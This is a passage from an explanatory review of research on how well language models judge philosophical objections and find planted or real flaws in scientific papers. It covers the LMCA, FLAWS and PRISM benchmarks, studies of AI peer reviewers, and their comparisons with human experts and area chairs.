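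The LMCA score in the index is also a different measure from the ranking error used in the 2025 ranking. Epoch AI describes the score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better, unlike with ranking error. Ranking error compares only objections to the same position, while the correlation covers the whole dataset. A model could therefore raise its correlation by recognizing which kinds of objections tend to be weak, without getting better at ordering the objections to any one position.

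Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain some unpredictable noise. Since a score of 100 is possible on each of the other tests, the index's ceiling is about 91. The best models were still well below 85 on LMCA in August 2026. Index scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. The index's website is updated as companies release new models, so the ranking may have changed since August.

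Models with greater general ability didn't always score higher on the index. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. These lower scores could reflect the index's other two tests as well as LMCA. Fable 5 also refused some questions, and Opus 5 answered those in its place.

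### How closely the experts agree

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues checked the ratings on a random sample of 52 objections to 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. The raters worked separately, then met to discuss their ratings. They were supposed to change a rating only if they heard a good reason, not just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured the distance between each rater's ratings and the group's final average as a weighted average of absolute differences. The experts' distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

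This comparison favors the experts, since their own ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses pairs of experts who rated the same objections in the wider dataset. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. A second expert differed from Cooper by 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5, and a third by 0.151, compared with 0.211. So GPT-5's ratings were 28% to 50% further from Cooper's than these experts' ratings were. The best models have improved since then.

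Some of the noise in the ratings comes from simple oversights. Cooper rechecked most of the 52 objections before seeing anyone else's ratings, and this reduced the distance between Cooper's ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. The experts also tended to estimate correctness roughly. Two of them gave the failed Aunt Dahlia objection a correctness of 0, even though its opening claim, that the argument is logically valid, is true.

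Large disagreements arose most often because raters read the texts differently or had different views about how much detail an objection needs. Raters can also differ about what background knowledge to assume. For example, one position in the wider dataset is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One objection relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. IVF selection changes *which* child is born, so it doesn't deafen a child who would otherwise have been able to hear. Many people find this view appealing at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it. A rater who takes those problems into account will rate the objection as weaker than one who judges it at face value.

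Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to gaps of 0.3 or less, but three remained. In one, the experts still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was the dispute about moving households to achieve ethnic balance.

The third was about the position that being poor doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can. The objection compares a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government removes at birth. Both face the same limits for almost their whole lives, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. All four experts gave this objection a centrality of 1, but their strength ratings were 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.83.

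Cases like this one are a problem for the idea that people can rate arguments without settling whether the conclusion is true. The objection appeals to an intuition, and people who already think that freedom depends on how others treat you are less likely to share it. But in another case, the experts agreed closely on how strong an objection was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. The test suggests that rating arguments makes the judgments less subjective, but not completely objective.

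### Relying on one main rater

Cooper gave the lowest strength rating in the freedom dispute and an overall rating of 0.35, while the other three experts gave overall ratings of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The 2025 ranking of models used only Cooper's ratings, so a model that agreed with the other three about this objection would have been further from the rating treated as correct.

The current LMCA score uses the experts' average, which reduces this problem only for objections with more than one rating. The August 2026 version has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 objections, so at most 679 objections have a second rating and more than half have only one. Cooper provided nearly all of those single ratings.

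A high LMCA score is mainly evidence that a model judges arguments as Cooper does. The agreement between experts suggests this is a reasonable standard. But the four people who did most of the rating had all helped create the dataset, and they discussed difficult cases together. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more.

### Why centrality and strength need to be multiplied

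Two experts can agree on how much an objection damages a position but divide that damage differently between centrality and strength. One position in the dataset praises approval voting because voters can honestly express their preferences without voting strategically. The objection imagines a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, it makes sense to vote only for A, so she has to think strategically.

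Cooper gave this objection a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 0.67. Lukas Finnveden, another rater, gave it a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94. Their strength ratings are 0.27 apart, but centrality multiplied by strength is almost the same for both, at 0.34 and 0.32. Both gave it an overall rating of 0.35.

Finnveden and Cooper may have had different targets in mind. Finnveden may have taken the objection to show only that approval voters sometimes have to think strategically, while Cooper may have taken it as an attack on the whole advantage the author claims. Scoring a model on strength alone would penalize it for using a different target from the expert's, even if its estimate of the damage matched the expert's. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity in so many cases that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about centrality or strength separately.

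So LMCA usually doesn't show why a model misjudged an objection. The model may have misunderstood what the argument depends on, or it may have accepted a bad reason for rejecting a premise. The Aunt Dahlia example is clearer than most, because everyone agreed on the centrality and only the strength was wrong. A test of centrality alone would have to name the premise being challenged, for example by asking how much of the argument would still hold if that premise were false.

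### Style cues

A model could do well on LMCA without following the arguments, by marking down objections that sound model-written and favoring long ones in the researchers' style.

At least one model had the opposite bias and favored model-written objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined 100 objections that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below. Before any training on the ratings, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rated the 58 model-written objections 0.72 on average and the 42 human-written ones 0.62. It gave 0.9 or above to 29% of the model-written objections and 10% of the human-written ones. Marking down objections that sound like a model would have improved its score.

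One explanation is that Qwen mistook fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. Another is that the researchers had chosen some of the model-written objections because model judges overrated them, so the human-written ones were easier to recognize as weak. Rewriting the objections in different words barely changed Qwen's ratings, so particular phrases are less likely to be responsible, but the rewritten objections could still have sounded confident.

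Using only human-written objections would remove the differences between human and model writing, but length could still be a clue.

### Scoring objections that models write

The LMCA score measures only how well models judge objections they are given. The model doesn't have to notice a flaw, because the objection already describes one. It also sees one objection at a time, so it never has to choose which to report. A model could score well on LMCA and still produce a list of generic complaints when asked to criticize an argument.

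Cooper and colleagues have a separate method for testing the objections that models write:

1. Choose a position that already has rated objections, such as three.
2. Ask the model being tested to write another objection to the same position.
3. Give a second model the rubric and the existing objections with their expert ratings.
4. Have the second model rate the new objection.

The existing ratings give the second model examples of how the experts interpreted this position. Suppose the model being tested repeated the claim that the first Aunt Dahlia premise contains an "ought". The examples would include the experts' rejection of this objection, so the second model would be less likely to repeat Opus 4's mistake. But the examples would help less if the new objection identified a flaw that nobody had rated before, so the second model's ratings may be least reliable for the most original objections.

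This method also needs the second model to give accurate scores, not just a good ranking. A score of 0.9 has to mean roughly what it means to an expert, or the method can't show whether a model can find a fatal flaw. The LMCA correlation doesn't test this, because the second model can rank objections correctly and still rate all of them too high.

Cooper and colleagues describe the second model's ratings as fairly accurate, but their announcement includes no error rate or scores for models' own objections. The index doesn't yet include this ability, though they hope to add it.

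## Finding planted errors that invalidate a paper's claims

Unlike ready-made objections, planted errors test whether a model can find a flaw in a paper by itself.

### How FLAWS plants an error

Xi and colleagues built FLAWS from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each went through the same steps:

1. **List the claims.** The model reads a paper and lists its main claims, leaving out any that evidence couldn't disprove.
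2. **Break each claim.** It rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual mistake that the authors could plausibly have made. The prompt rules out typos and sentences that flatly contradict their neighbors.
3. **Remove invalid errors.** A fresh copy of the model rejects any edit that openly admits the mistake or only restates a limitation of the paper.
4. **Remove easy errors.** Another copy rejects errors that look too easy. A third copy, told that someone has broken a claim, searches the altered paper, and the researchers discard whatever it finds.
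5. **Rebuild the paper.** The researchers produce a new PDF with one error in it.

Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote, 468 (5%) passed every stage, compared with 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025 (32%). Keeping one error per paper from each model left 713 altered papers.

One of them is about reviewers who collude to review each other's work. Conferences let reviewers bid for papers, then assign papers using a score that also depends on how similar each paper is to the reviewer's own research. Without a bid, the score is half the similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Gemini changed what a bid does:

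original score with a bid = ½ × similarity × 2

altered score with a bid = ½ × similarity + 0.1

Suppose a colluder's similarity to a paper is 0.52, the average in one of the study's datasets. Under the original formula, a bid raises the colluder's score from 0.26 to 0.52, which is higher than the score of anyone who didn't bid. Under the altered formula, it rises only to 0.36, and the colluder loses to any non-bidder with a similarity above 0.72. The paper claims that undetected colluders can get up to 30% of the papers they target. With the altered formula, bids have so little influence that the method no longer supports this claim.

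Each tested model reads the PDF and returns up to ten suspect passages, most significant first. It gets credit if any passage matches the altered text or another part of the paper that the error affects, and it doesn't have to explain what is wrong. On the collusion paper, Gemini returned four passages and missed the error. Grok 4 returned seven and put the formula sixth, behind five passages about the study's data and its simplified model of collusion.

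### What the rankings show

GPT-5 did best. It flagged the planted error in 39% of papers, but in about half of those it ranked at least three other passages higher.

A longer list is more likely to include the error by chance, so the table also compares each model's ranking with a random one. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Error ranked first | In top 3 | In top 10 | Average list length | Share of found errors in top 3 | Rough share if shuffled |
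|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 | 49% | 35% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 | 46% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 70% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 | 59% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 | 79% | 79% |

GPT-5's order was somewhat better than a shuffled one, while Gemini's was no better. The true gaps are probably smaller, because several passages can match the same error, which would also help a shuffled list.

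GPT-5 listed the planted error first in 9% of papers. Reordering its lists perfectly would raise that only to 39%, because it didn't flag the error in the other 61%.

These figures slightly understate GPT-5's ability, because the test includes errors that it wrote and had already failed to find. Of the errors that Gemini wrote, GPT-5 found 21.9% in its top three and 44.0% in its top ten. The automatic scoring seems reliable, since it matched human judgment in 246 of 253 cases.

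*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviews from three conferences, is much more optimistic about ranking and calls ordering flaws by importance a solved problem for modern language models. But it also finds that some reviewing systems miss critical flaws that human reviewers catch, so a system can rank the flaws it lists well and still omit the most important one.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the FLAWS results date from 2025, and newer ones have done much better on similar tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of them when writing a free-form review, with rates from 22% to 80% depending on the type of error. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open reviewing models specialized in machine learning caught less than 3% of errors overall and missed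 nearly all of the blatant ones.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so combining their outputs finds many more errors, but it also gives the reader a longer list to check. Litvak didn't measure how many of the systems' other complaints were false. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. This gap is worrying because the assumption an argument depends on is often one that the author never wrote down.

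Neither result is directly comparable with FLAWS, because the papers are different, not every error behind these results would invalidate a main claim, and FLAWS removed the easy errors.

### Errors near and far from the main claim

Every error in FLAWS targets a key claim. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compares planted errors of this kind with minor ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each of 257 AI papers into a map of claims, evidence, methods and experimental details. Distance from a main claim on this map is a rough measure of centrality. A main claim is at distance 0, anything linked directly to it is at distance 1, and so on. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the original, which produced 1,164 altered papers.

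AI systems wrote ordinary reviews of the altered papers, and a model judge checked whether each review identified the contradiction. The table shows detection rates for a simple reviewing system run with two models, and for the team's system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), which also uses Claude Sonnet 4.

| Distance from main claim | Simple system, GPT | Simple system, Claude Sonnet 4 | MLR, one review | MLR, any of four reviews |
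|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 22.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| All distances | 6.4% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 41.0% |

Both the model and the method made a difference. Some of the gain from switching to Claude may come from reading whole papers, because the GPT version truncated long ones. MLR outlines the paper, takes detailed notes, and then writes the review. Combining the three steps in one prompt lowered its overall detection rate by only about 3.5 points, so the instruction to understand the paper first may matter more than the separate readings.

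The judge also accepted only 86.8% of MLR's correct detections, though it almost never accepted a false one. Correcting for this would raise MLR's score from 60.8% to about 70%.

Teo and colleagues take the steady decline with distance as evidence that their scale measures severity. But errors in main claims may simply be easier to see. One paper is about protecting CLIP, a model that links images with text, from images altered to fool it. The edit at distance 0 changes the claim that CLIP can defend itself to say that it can't, which the rest of the paper contradicts. The edit at distance 3 changes several experimental settings, including a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Unless the paper gives the old values elsewhere, a reader can't tell that the new ones are wrong.

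So these reviews catch contradictions of headline claims more often than minor ones, as they should. But this doesn't show that the systems compared the two kinds of error and chose to report the more serious one.

### Comparing reviews of two versions

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether a broken argument changes a review. They first mapped each paper's "research logic", in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's findings. They assumed that a finding needs all its conclusions and that a conclusion needs all its results. If that is right, each of those conclusions and results has a centrality of 1.

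GPT-4o-mini drew the maps and then broke one link at a time:

- **Finding:** It presented a correlation as a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition.
- **Conclusion:** It added a result that no experiment had produced.
- **Result:** It weakened or reversed a result, so that the conclusion no longer followed.

In one paper, a training method called MFT raises a model's accuracy on a set of math problems by 5%. The altered version keeps that figure but adds that the researchers observed "an even greater improvement of 7%". None of the experiments supports the 7% figure.

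Reviews can change even when a paper's content doesn't, so the researchers also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables. They made 391 broken versions and 540 harmless ones from 133 papers. For each version, they measured how the review differed from the original paper's review in the number of comments on research logic, the share of positive comments and the overall score.

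The broken logic had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures for any reviewing system, including GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and several systems built for reviewing.

To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a good reviewer by adding a comment about the flaw to an existing review and lowering the score. The simulated reviewer's responses to broken and harmless versions differed by an average of 1.70 standard deviations, while no real system exceeded 0.13.

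This is good evidence that the systems didn't react strongly, but they may have reacted a little. Even a harmless edit changed many of the points in their reviews, so a small effect could be lost in that variation. The measures could also miss a review that raised the planted flaw in place of a minor complaint about the method and kept the same score.

The flaws may not have deserved a strong reaction either. Human checkers agreed that about 90% of the edits they examined made the paper less sound, but a paper can be less sound without being invalid. Deleting the false 7% figure from the MFT paper would leave the 5% improvement intact, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a correction without thinking much less of the method.

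### Errors that stay in the notes

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of these papers to test directly whether a review mentions the planted error. Its system, also called ProReviewer, is built on a small, 8-billion-parameter model. The system reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. It labels each claim unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and can change the label as it reads further. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite log entries.

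ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the planted errors. The best prompted system, AI-Scientist-v2, reached 21% with a model about fifty times larger. Almost all of the difference came from altered findings, where ProReviewer caught 24% and AI-Scientist-v2 caught 9%. On altered results the rates were 29% and 26%, and on altered conclusions both systems caught 27%.

The log makes it possible to see where ProReviewer went wrong. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed errors of each type and found different problems:

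- **Results:** In about half of the cases, ProReviewer didn't check a changed number against the relevant table or figure. It could accept a claim of improvement even though the altered table no longer showed one.
- **Findings:** The hardest cases reversed cause and effect. There were 12 of these in the sample, and the system mentioned only three of them, all vaguely.
- **Conclusions:** In 44% of the cases, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review left it out.

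In one example of the last problem, the log listed a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results. The final review instead cited missing baselines and limited ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), criticisms that would fit many machine-learning papers.

If the sample is representative, the log contained about 59% of the altered conclusions (the 27% that reached the review plus 44% of the remaining 73%), and ProReviewer left more than half of the errors it recorded out of its review. Testing only the final review would greatly understate how often the system noticed these errors.

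Still, recording a problem in a log is easier than recognizing that it is important. One log had 50 entries, but its review listed only five weaknesses. Leaving a planted error out of the review may sometimes have been sensible, if the error was no more damaging than the false 7% in the MFT paper.

### Stating a flaw without rejecting the problem

That excuse doesn't apply to Yang and Wang's test, where every flaw makes a mechanics problem physically impossible. Recent models failed to reject such a problem in 12 replies, and in 11 of those they stated the flaw and then solved a corrected version. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose and not in the structured answer that a program would read.

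Recent models mainly needed to act on what they had already said, but older models needed to reason better about the flaw. On 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 failed to reject 23 problems. It stated the flaw in eight of those replies, but in five of the eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

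Models that solved more ordinary problems didn't always reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

How often a model rejects a problem can also change between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompts. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results normally vary that much.

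The retest that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" took place at the same time as that later run. The table shows how the new wording changed the results for the three models that completed both runs.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Valid problems solved (of 30) | Pairs with both right (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
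| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |

The new wording probably made it easier for Opus 5 to report flaws it could already detect, since it had stated the flaw in every miss in its first run. Opus 4.8 had usually not mentioned the flaw before, so the wording may also have prompted it to check. Sonnet 5.5 solved fewer valid problems, which left it with one fewer pair right overall.

Eight of the 12 original failures were on problems about a beam with a faulty gauge reading. Setting aside one bad reading is a natural fix for these problems, so models might be less willing to repair other kinds of flaw.

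### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones because they don't fit the surrounding text. When people checked 50 of the contradictions in *Beyond Imitation*, they said 34% didn't flow naturally from the sentences around them, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. FLAWS seems to have avoided this problem, since its human checkers saw no surface inconsistencies.

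Teo and colleagues also tested MLR on real errors, using 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn. MLR reported a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26% of the papers, and exactly the same problem for 16%. The best of the other systems reached 18% and 9%. MLR's rates are far below its 61% for planted errors in main claims. Unnatural edits may have made the planted errors easier to find, but other factors could also explain the gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. Some notices were also vague, such as one that gave the reason as "a flaw in Lemma 9". MLR's review of that paper included a concern about whether Lemmas 7 and 9 were properly established, but the judge didn't count this as an exact match.

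A paper may also have serious errors besides the planted one. Comparing two versions of the same paper largely avoids this problem, because both contain the original errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows an original experiment design next to a version with a planted flaw and asks which is sounder. Human experts make the same choice, then see the flaw and judge whether it is valid and serious enough to matter. The expert review is a good check on the planted flaws, but showing both versions makes the flaws easier to notice, since readers can look for what changed.

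How many errors a model reports also depends on the wording of the prompt. FLAWS prompts models to find errors, while most of the other tests of papers described here prompt them to write reviews. A reviewer also has to consider novelty, clarity and importance, and may leave out an error after noticing it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when one extra sentence told them to verify the paper's content. The models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they were shown the figures as well as the text.

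Human reviewers may do no better than language models when nobody tells them to look for a planted error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. So a low detection rate in AI-written reviews doesn't show that the model is worse than human reviewers.

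## Telling fatal problems from minor ones in peer review

Tests with planted errors have known answers, but they rarely require a critic to choose between several real faults. Peer reviewers constantly have to, because most papers have many weaknesses and an editor needs to know which, if any, should prevent publication. Several studies from 2026 compared AI reviews with the judgments of scientists, conference officials or other models. Their conclusions range from near-perfect prioritization to frequent false alarms.

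### Ratings from 45 scientists

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the pre-review versions of 82 papers that *Nature* and its sister journals later published, along with any supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists then rated the 2,960 criticisms in the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews.

The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. A criticism passed overall if it was correct, had the highest significance rating and had enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

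| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. Only GPT-5.2's overall lead over the best humans was statistically significant.

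The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. This affects the comparison because a reviewer who reports two serious problems and then ten typos will have a lower pass rate than one who stops after the serious problems. The scientists gave passing ratings to 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2 (counting a criticism twice if two scientists passed it). An author would therefore have received about twice as many valuable criticisms from the best human reviewer, but also more weak ones.

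A longer AI review isn't necessarily worse. Kim and colleagues later built a reviewing tool and used a model to judge its output. Raising GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen increased the average number from 3.6 to 7.4, while the pass rate stayed about the same (93.8% and 95.5%). The longer reviews included 42% of the best human criticisms, up from 27%. But with a different tool, OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 18.6 criticisms per paper and only 58% passed, compared with 71% in Kim and colleagues' tool with a limit of five.

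Criticisms qualified for the highest significance rating if they would meaningfully improve the paper, a much lower bar than being fatal. The journals eventually published all 82 papers, so few probably had a flaw that the authors couldn't fix. The study is good evidence that AI reviewers can select worthwhile criticisms, but it barely tests whether they can recognize a fatal one.

### Misjudging what is normal in a field

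The scientists also wrote comments about the reviews. Kim and colleagues found 260 comments that described a weakness of the AI reviewers compared with the human ones. The most common complaints were that an AI reviewer:

- treated normal practice in the field as a fault (54 comments)
- made overly harsh or unrealistic demands (46)
- said that something was missing when the paper included it (37)
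- repeated what the other AI reviewers said (28)
- was vague or long-winded, or didn't recommend anything specific (24).

The first two complaints, which together make up 38% of the total, are mostly about severity. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Their absence gives little reason to doubt this paper's result, though an outsider might reasonably think that physicists as a field should share more.

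The third complaint is that AI reviewers sometimes misread papers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on future air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles in the region. Ignoring the bias would have been a serious problem, but the paper described a correction for it. In the terms used for rating arguments, the objection had high centrality but no strength. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the AI reviewers handle long material. When the reviewers run out of room, they summarize what they have read and can lose details.

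These two mistakes need different solutions. A model that could keep the whole paper in view might not have made the air-pollution mistake, but it could still have made the CERN one, because the paper doesn't say what physicists normally publish.

The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). One scientist said reviewing code took too long to do regularly.

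### How much AI reviewers repeat each other

Kim and colleagues measured overlap by pairing each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it is because they depend on how many criticisms each review contains. AI reviews had 4.2 criticisms on average, so comparing two of them gives about 18 pairs, and 21% of 18 is between three and four matches. Comparing two human reviews of average length gives about 77 pairs, and 3% of 77 is two or three matches. The number of matches is similar, but the shared criticisms make up most of an AI review and less than a third of a human one.

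An AI reviewer repeated a human reviewer's criticisms about as often as another human did (27% versus 26%). Combining three AI reviewers had limited benefits. Together they commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticized, but made only 46% of the human's specific criticisms, because they often raised a different problem with the same part.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, 82% were correct, but the scientists gave the highest significance rating to 58% of the correct ones, compared with 64% of AI criticisms that a human had also made.

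This overlap makes agreement a less reliable sign that a problem is important. If three human reviewers independently raise the same problem, an editor has good reason to take it seriously. But three AI reviewers might raise it because they share a habit, such as requesting more documentation for every paper.

### Comparing AI reviews with area chairs' decisions

Jin tested whether AI reviewers recognize the concerns that lead a conference to reject a paper. The sample had 48 AI safety papers from three machine-learning conferences, half accepted and half rejected. Human reviewers raised 670 separate concerns. The area chairs treated 79 of these as decisive, all on rejected papers, an average of just over three each.

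Language models split the human and AI reviews into single concerns and matched them by asking whether fixing one would also fix the other:

- **Exact match:** fixing either concern would fix the other.
- **Partial match:** fixing one would fix the other, but not the reverse.
- **Related:** the concerns are about similar topics but describe different problems. These don't count as matches.

Suppose a human reviewer's comment calls for more benchmarks, and an AI reviewer's comment calls for more benchmarks, statistical tests and an error analysis. This is a partial match, because adding benchmarks would fully address the human's comment but only part of the AI's. In an audit, 59% of the matching errors involved bundled demands like these, which the matching system tended to treat as exact matches. This mistake doesn't change whether the AI reviewer gets credit for finding the concern, because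 partial and exact matches both count.

Jin tested four reviewing systems, pairing them with Claude Opus or GPT-4o for six combinations in total. One system used a single prompt. AI Scientist revised its review in several rounds, OpenAIReview worked through the paper in stages, and MARG had several copies of a model discuss it. The table shows how many of the area chairs' decisive concerns each combination found on rejected papers, and how many of its own concerns it wrongly marked as decisive on accepted papers.

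| System | Concerns per paper | Decisive concerns found | Found in top three | Wrongly marked decisive | Wrongly marked in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 10.6 | 68% | 35% | 49% | 91% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 11.5 | 65% | 37% | 36% | 90% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 8.3 | 22% | 10% | 37% | 70% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 5.2 | 26% | 20% | 25% | 38% |
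| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37% | 33% | 55% | 78% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10.1 | 31% | 16% | 10% | 28% |

Five of the six combinations marked between 25% and 55% of their concerns on accepted papers as decisive. In one example, a human reviewer noted that an accepted paper lacked formal validation of the method used to estimate its main metric, a concern the area chair considered resolved. Claude Opus, with the single prompt, went further and claimed that the method didn't work. It wrote that the estimate "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", which Jin's analysis classed as fatal.

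Some of the inflation may come from how Jin measured severity. Most of the systems don't label their concerns as decisive, so a language model inferred the labels from the text. The single-prompt system has a section called "potential reasons for rejection", and the analysis treated concerns listed there as decisive, though even a fair reviewer of an excellent paper would have to write something there.

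But the form can't explain all of the harshness, because AI Scientist gives an explicit verdict and, with Claude Opus, still accepted only 8% of the papers that the conferences had accepted.

On rejected papers, Claude Opus with the single prompt found 68% of the decisive concerns but only 48% of those the area chairs considered resolved. It was therefore more likely to find the problems that mattered, even though its severity labels identified them poorly. GPT-4o with the same prompt found 24% of the decisive concerns and 33% of the resolved ones.

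### What long lists hide

Jin's results include separate figures for the three most severe concerns. MARG had the lowest overall rate of false alarms, at 10% of its concerns on accepted papers. It raised almost 11 concerns per paper, so about one per paper was a false alarm. Among its top three concerns, the rate was 28%, or 0.8 false alarms per paper. Most of MARG's false alarms were therefore among the concerns a busy author would read first, and its overall rate was low partly because it also raised many less severe concerns, few of which were false alarms.

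Jin ordered concerns by severity and used the decisive label to break ties, so the top-three rate will nearly always be higher than the overall rate. The differences between systems are more informative. The top three concerns about an accepted paper would include, on average, almost three false alarms from Claude Opus with the single prompt, but fewer than one from MARG.

The systems also failed to prioritize some important concerns in their long lists. Claude Opus with the single prompt included 68% of the decisive concerns in its full reviews but only 35% in its top three, so it left about half of the ones it found out of the top three. Rejected papers averaged just over three decisive concerns each, so a perfect top three would have included most of them.

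In the FLAWS tests, GPT-5 usually failed because it never listed the planted error. Here, the best systems listed most of the decisive concerns, so better ranking would have helped them a lot. MARG and OpenAIReview would have gained less, since they missed more than two-thirds of the decisive concerns altogether.

### Why PRISM found near-perfect prioritization

*PRISM* compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews from five AI systems published in 2024 and 2025. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws, while the human reviewers found 31%. The other four systems found between 20% and 35%.

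Nobody knew the full set of flaws in each paper, so the researchers combined the flaws that human and AI reviewers had raised. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, removed the ones it considered false and labeled the rest critical or minor. This method favors reviewers who list many flaws, because every flaw they raise that isn't removed counts as correct. Reviewer2 listed unusually many and found the largest share of the minor flaws (47%, compared with 25% for humans). Its lead shows that it was thorough, but not that it was good at telling critical flaws from minor ones.

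The judge rated every false criticism it found in the human and AI reviews as minor. This result depends on how well the judge could recognize false criticisms and assess their severity. It agreed with human experts 78% of the time on whether a flaw was valid, but its agreement with them on severity was only 0.33 after adjusting for chance. It may also have tended to label false criticisms as minor because they didn't describe a real problem.

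The prioritization scores were close to 1 for everyone, ranging from 0.967 to 0.984. The score gives each critical flaw a value of 2 and each minor flaw a value of 1, and reduces that value the later the flaw appears:

prioritization score = sum of [value ÷ log₂(position + 1)] ÷ the same sum for the best possible order

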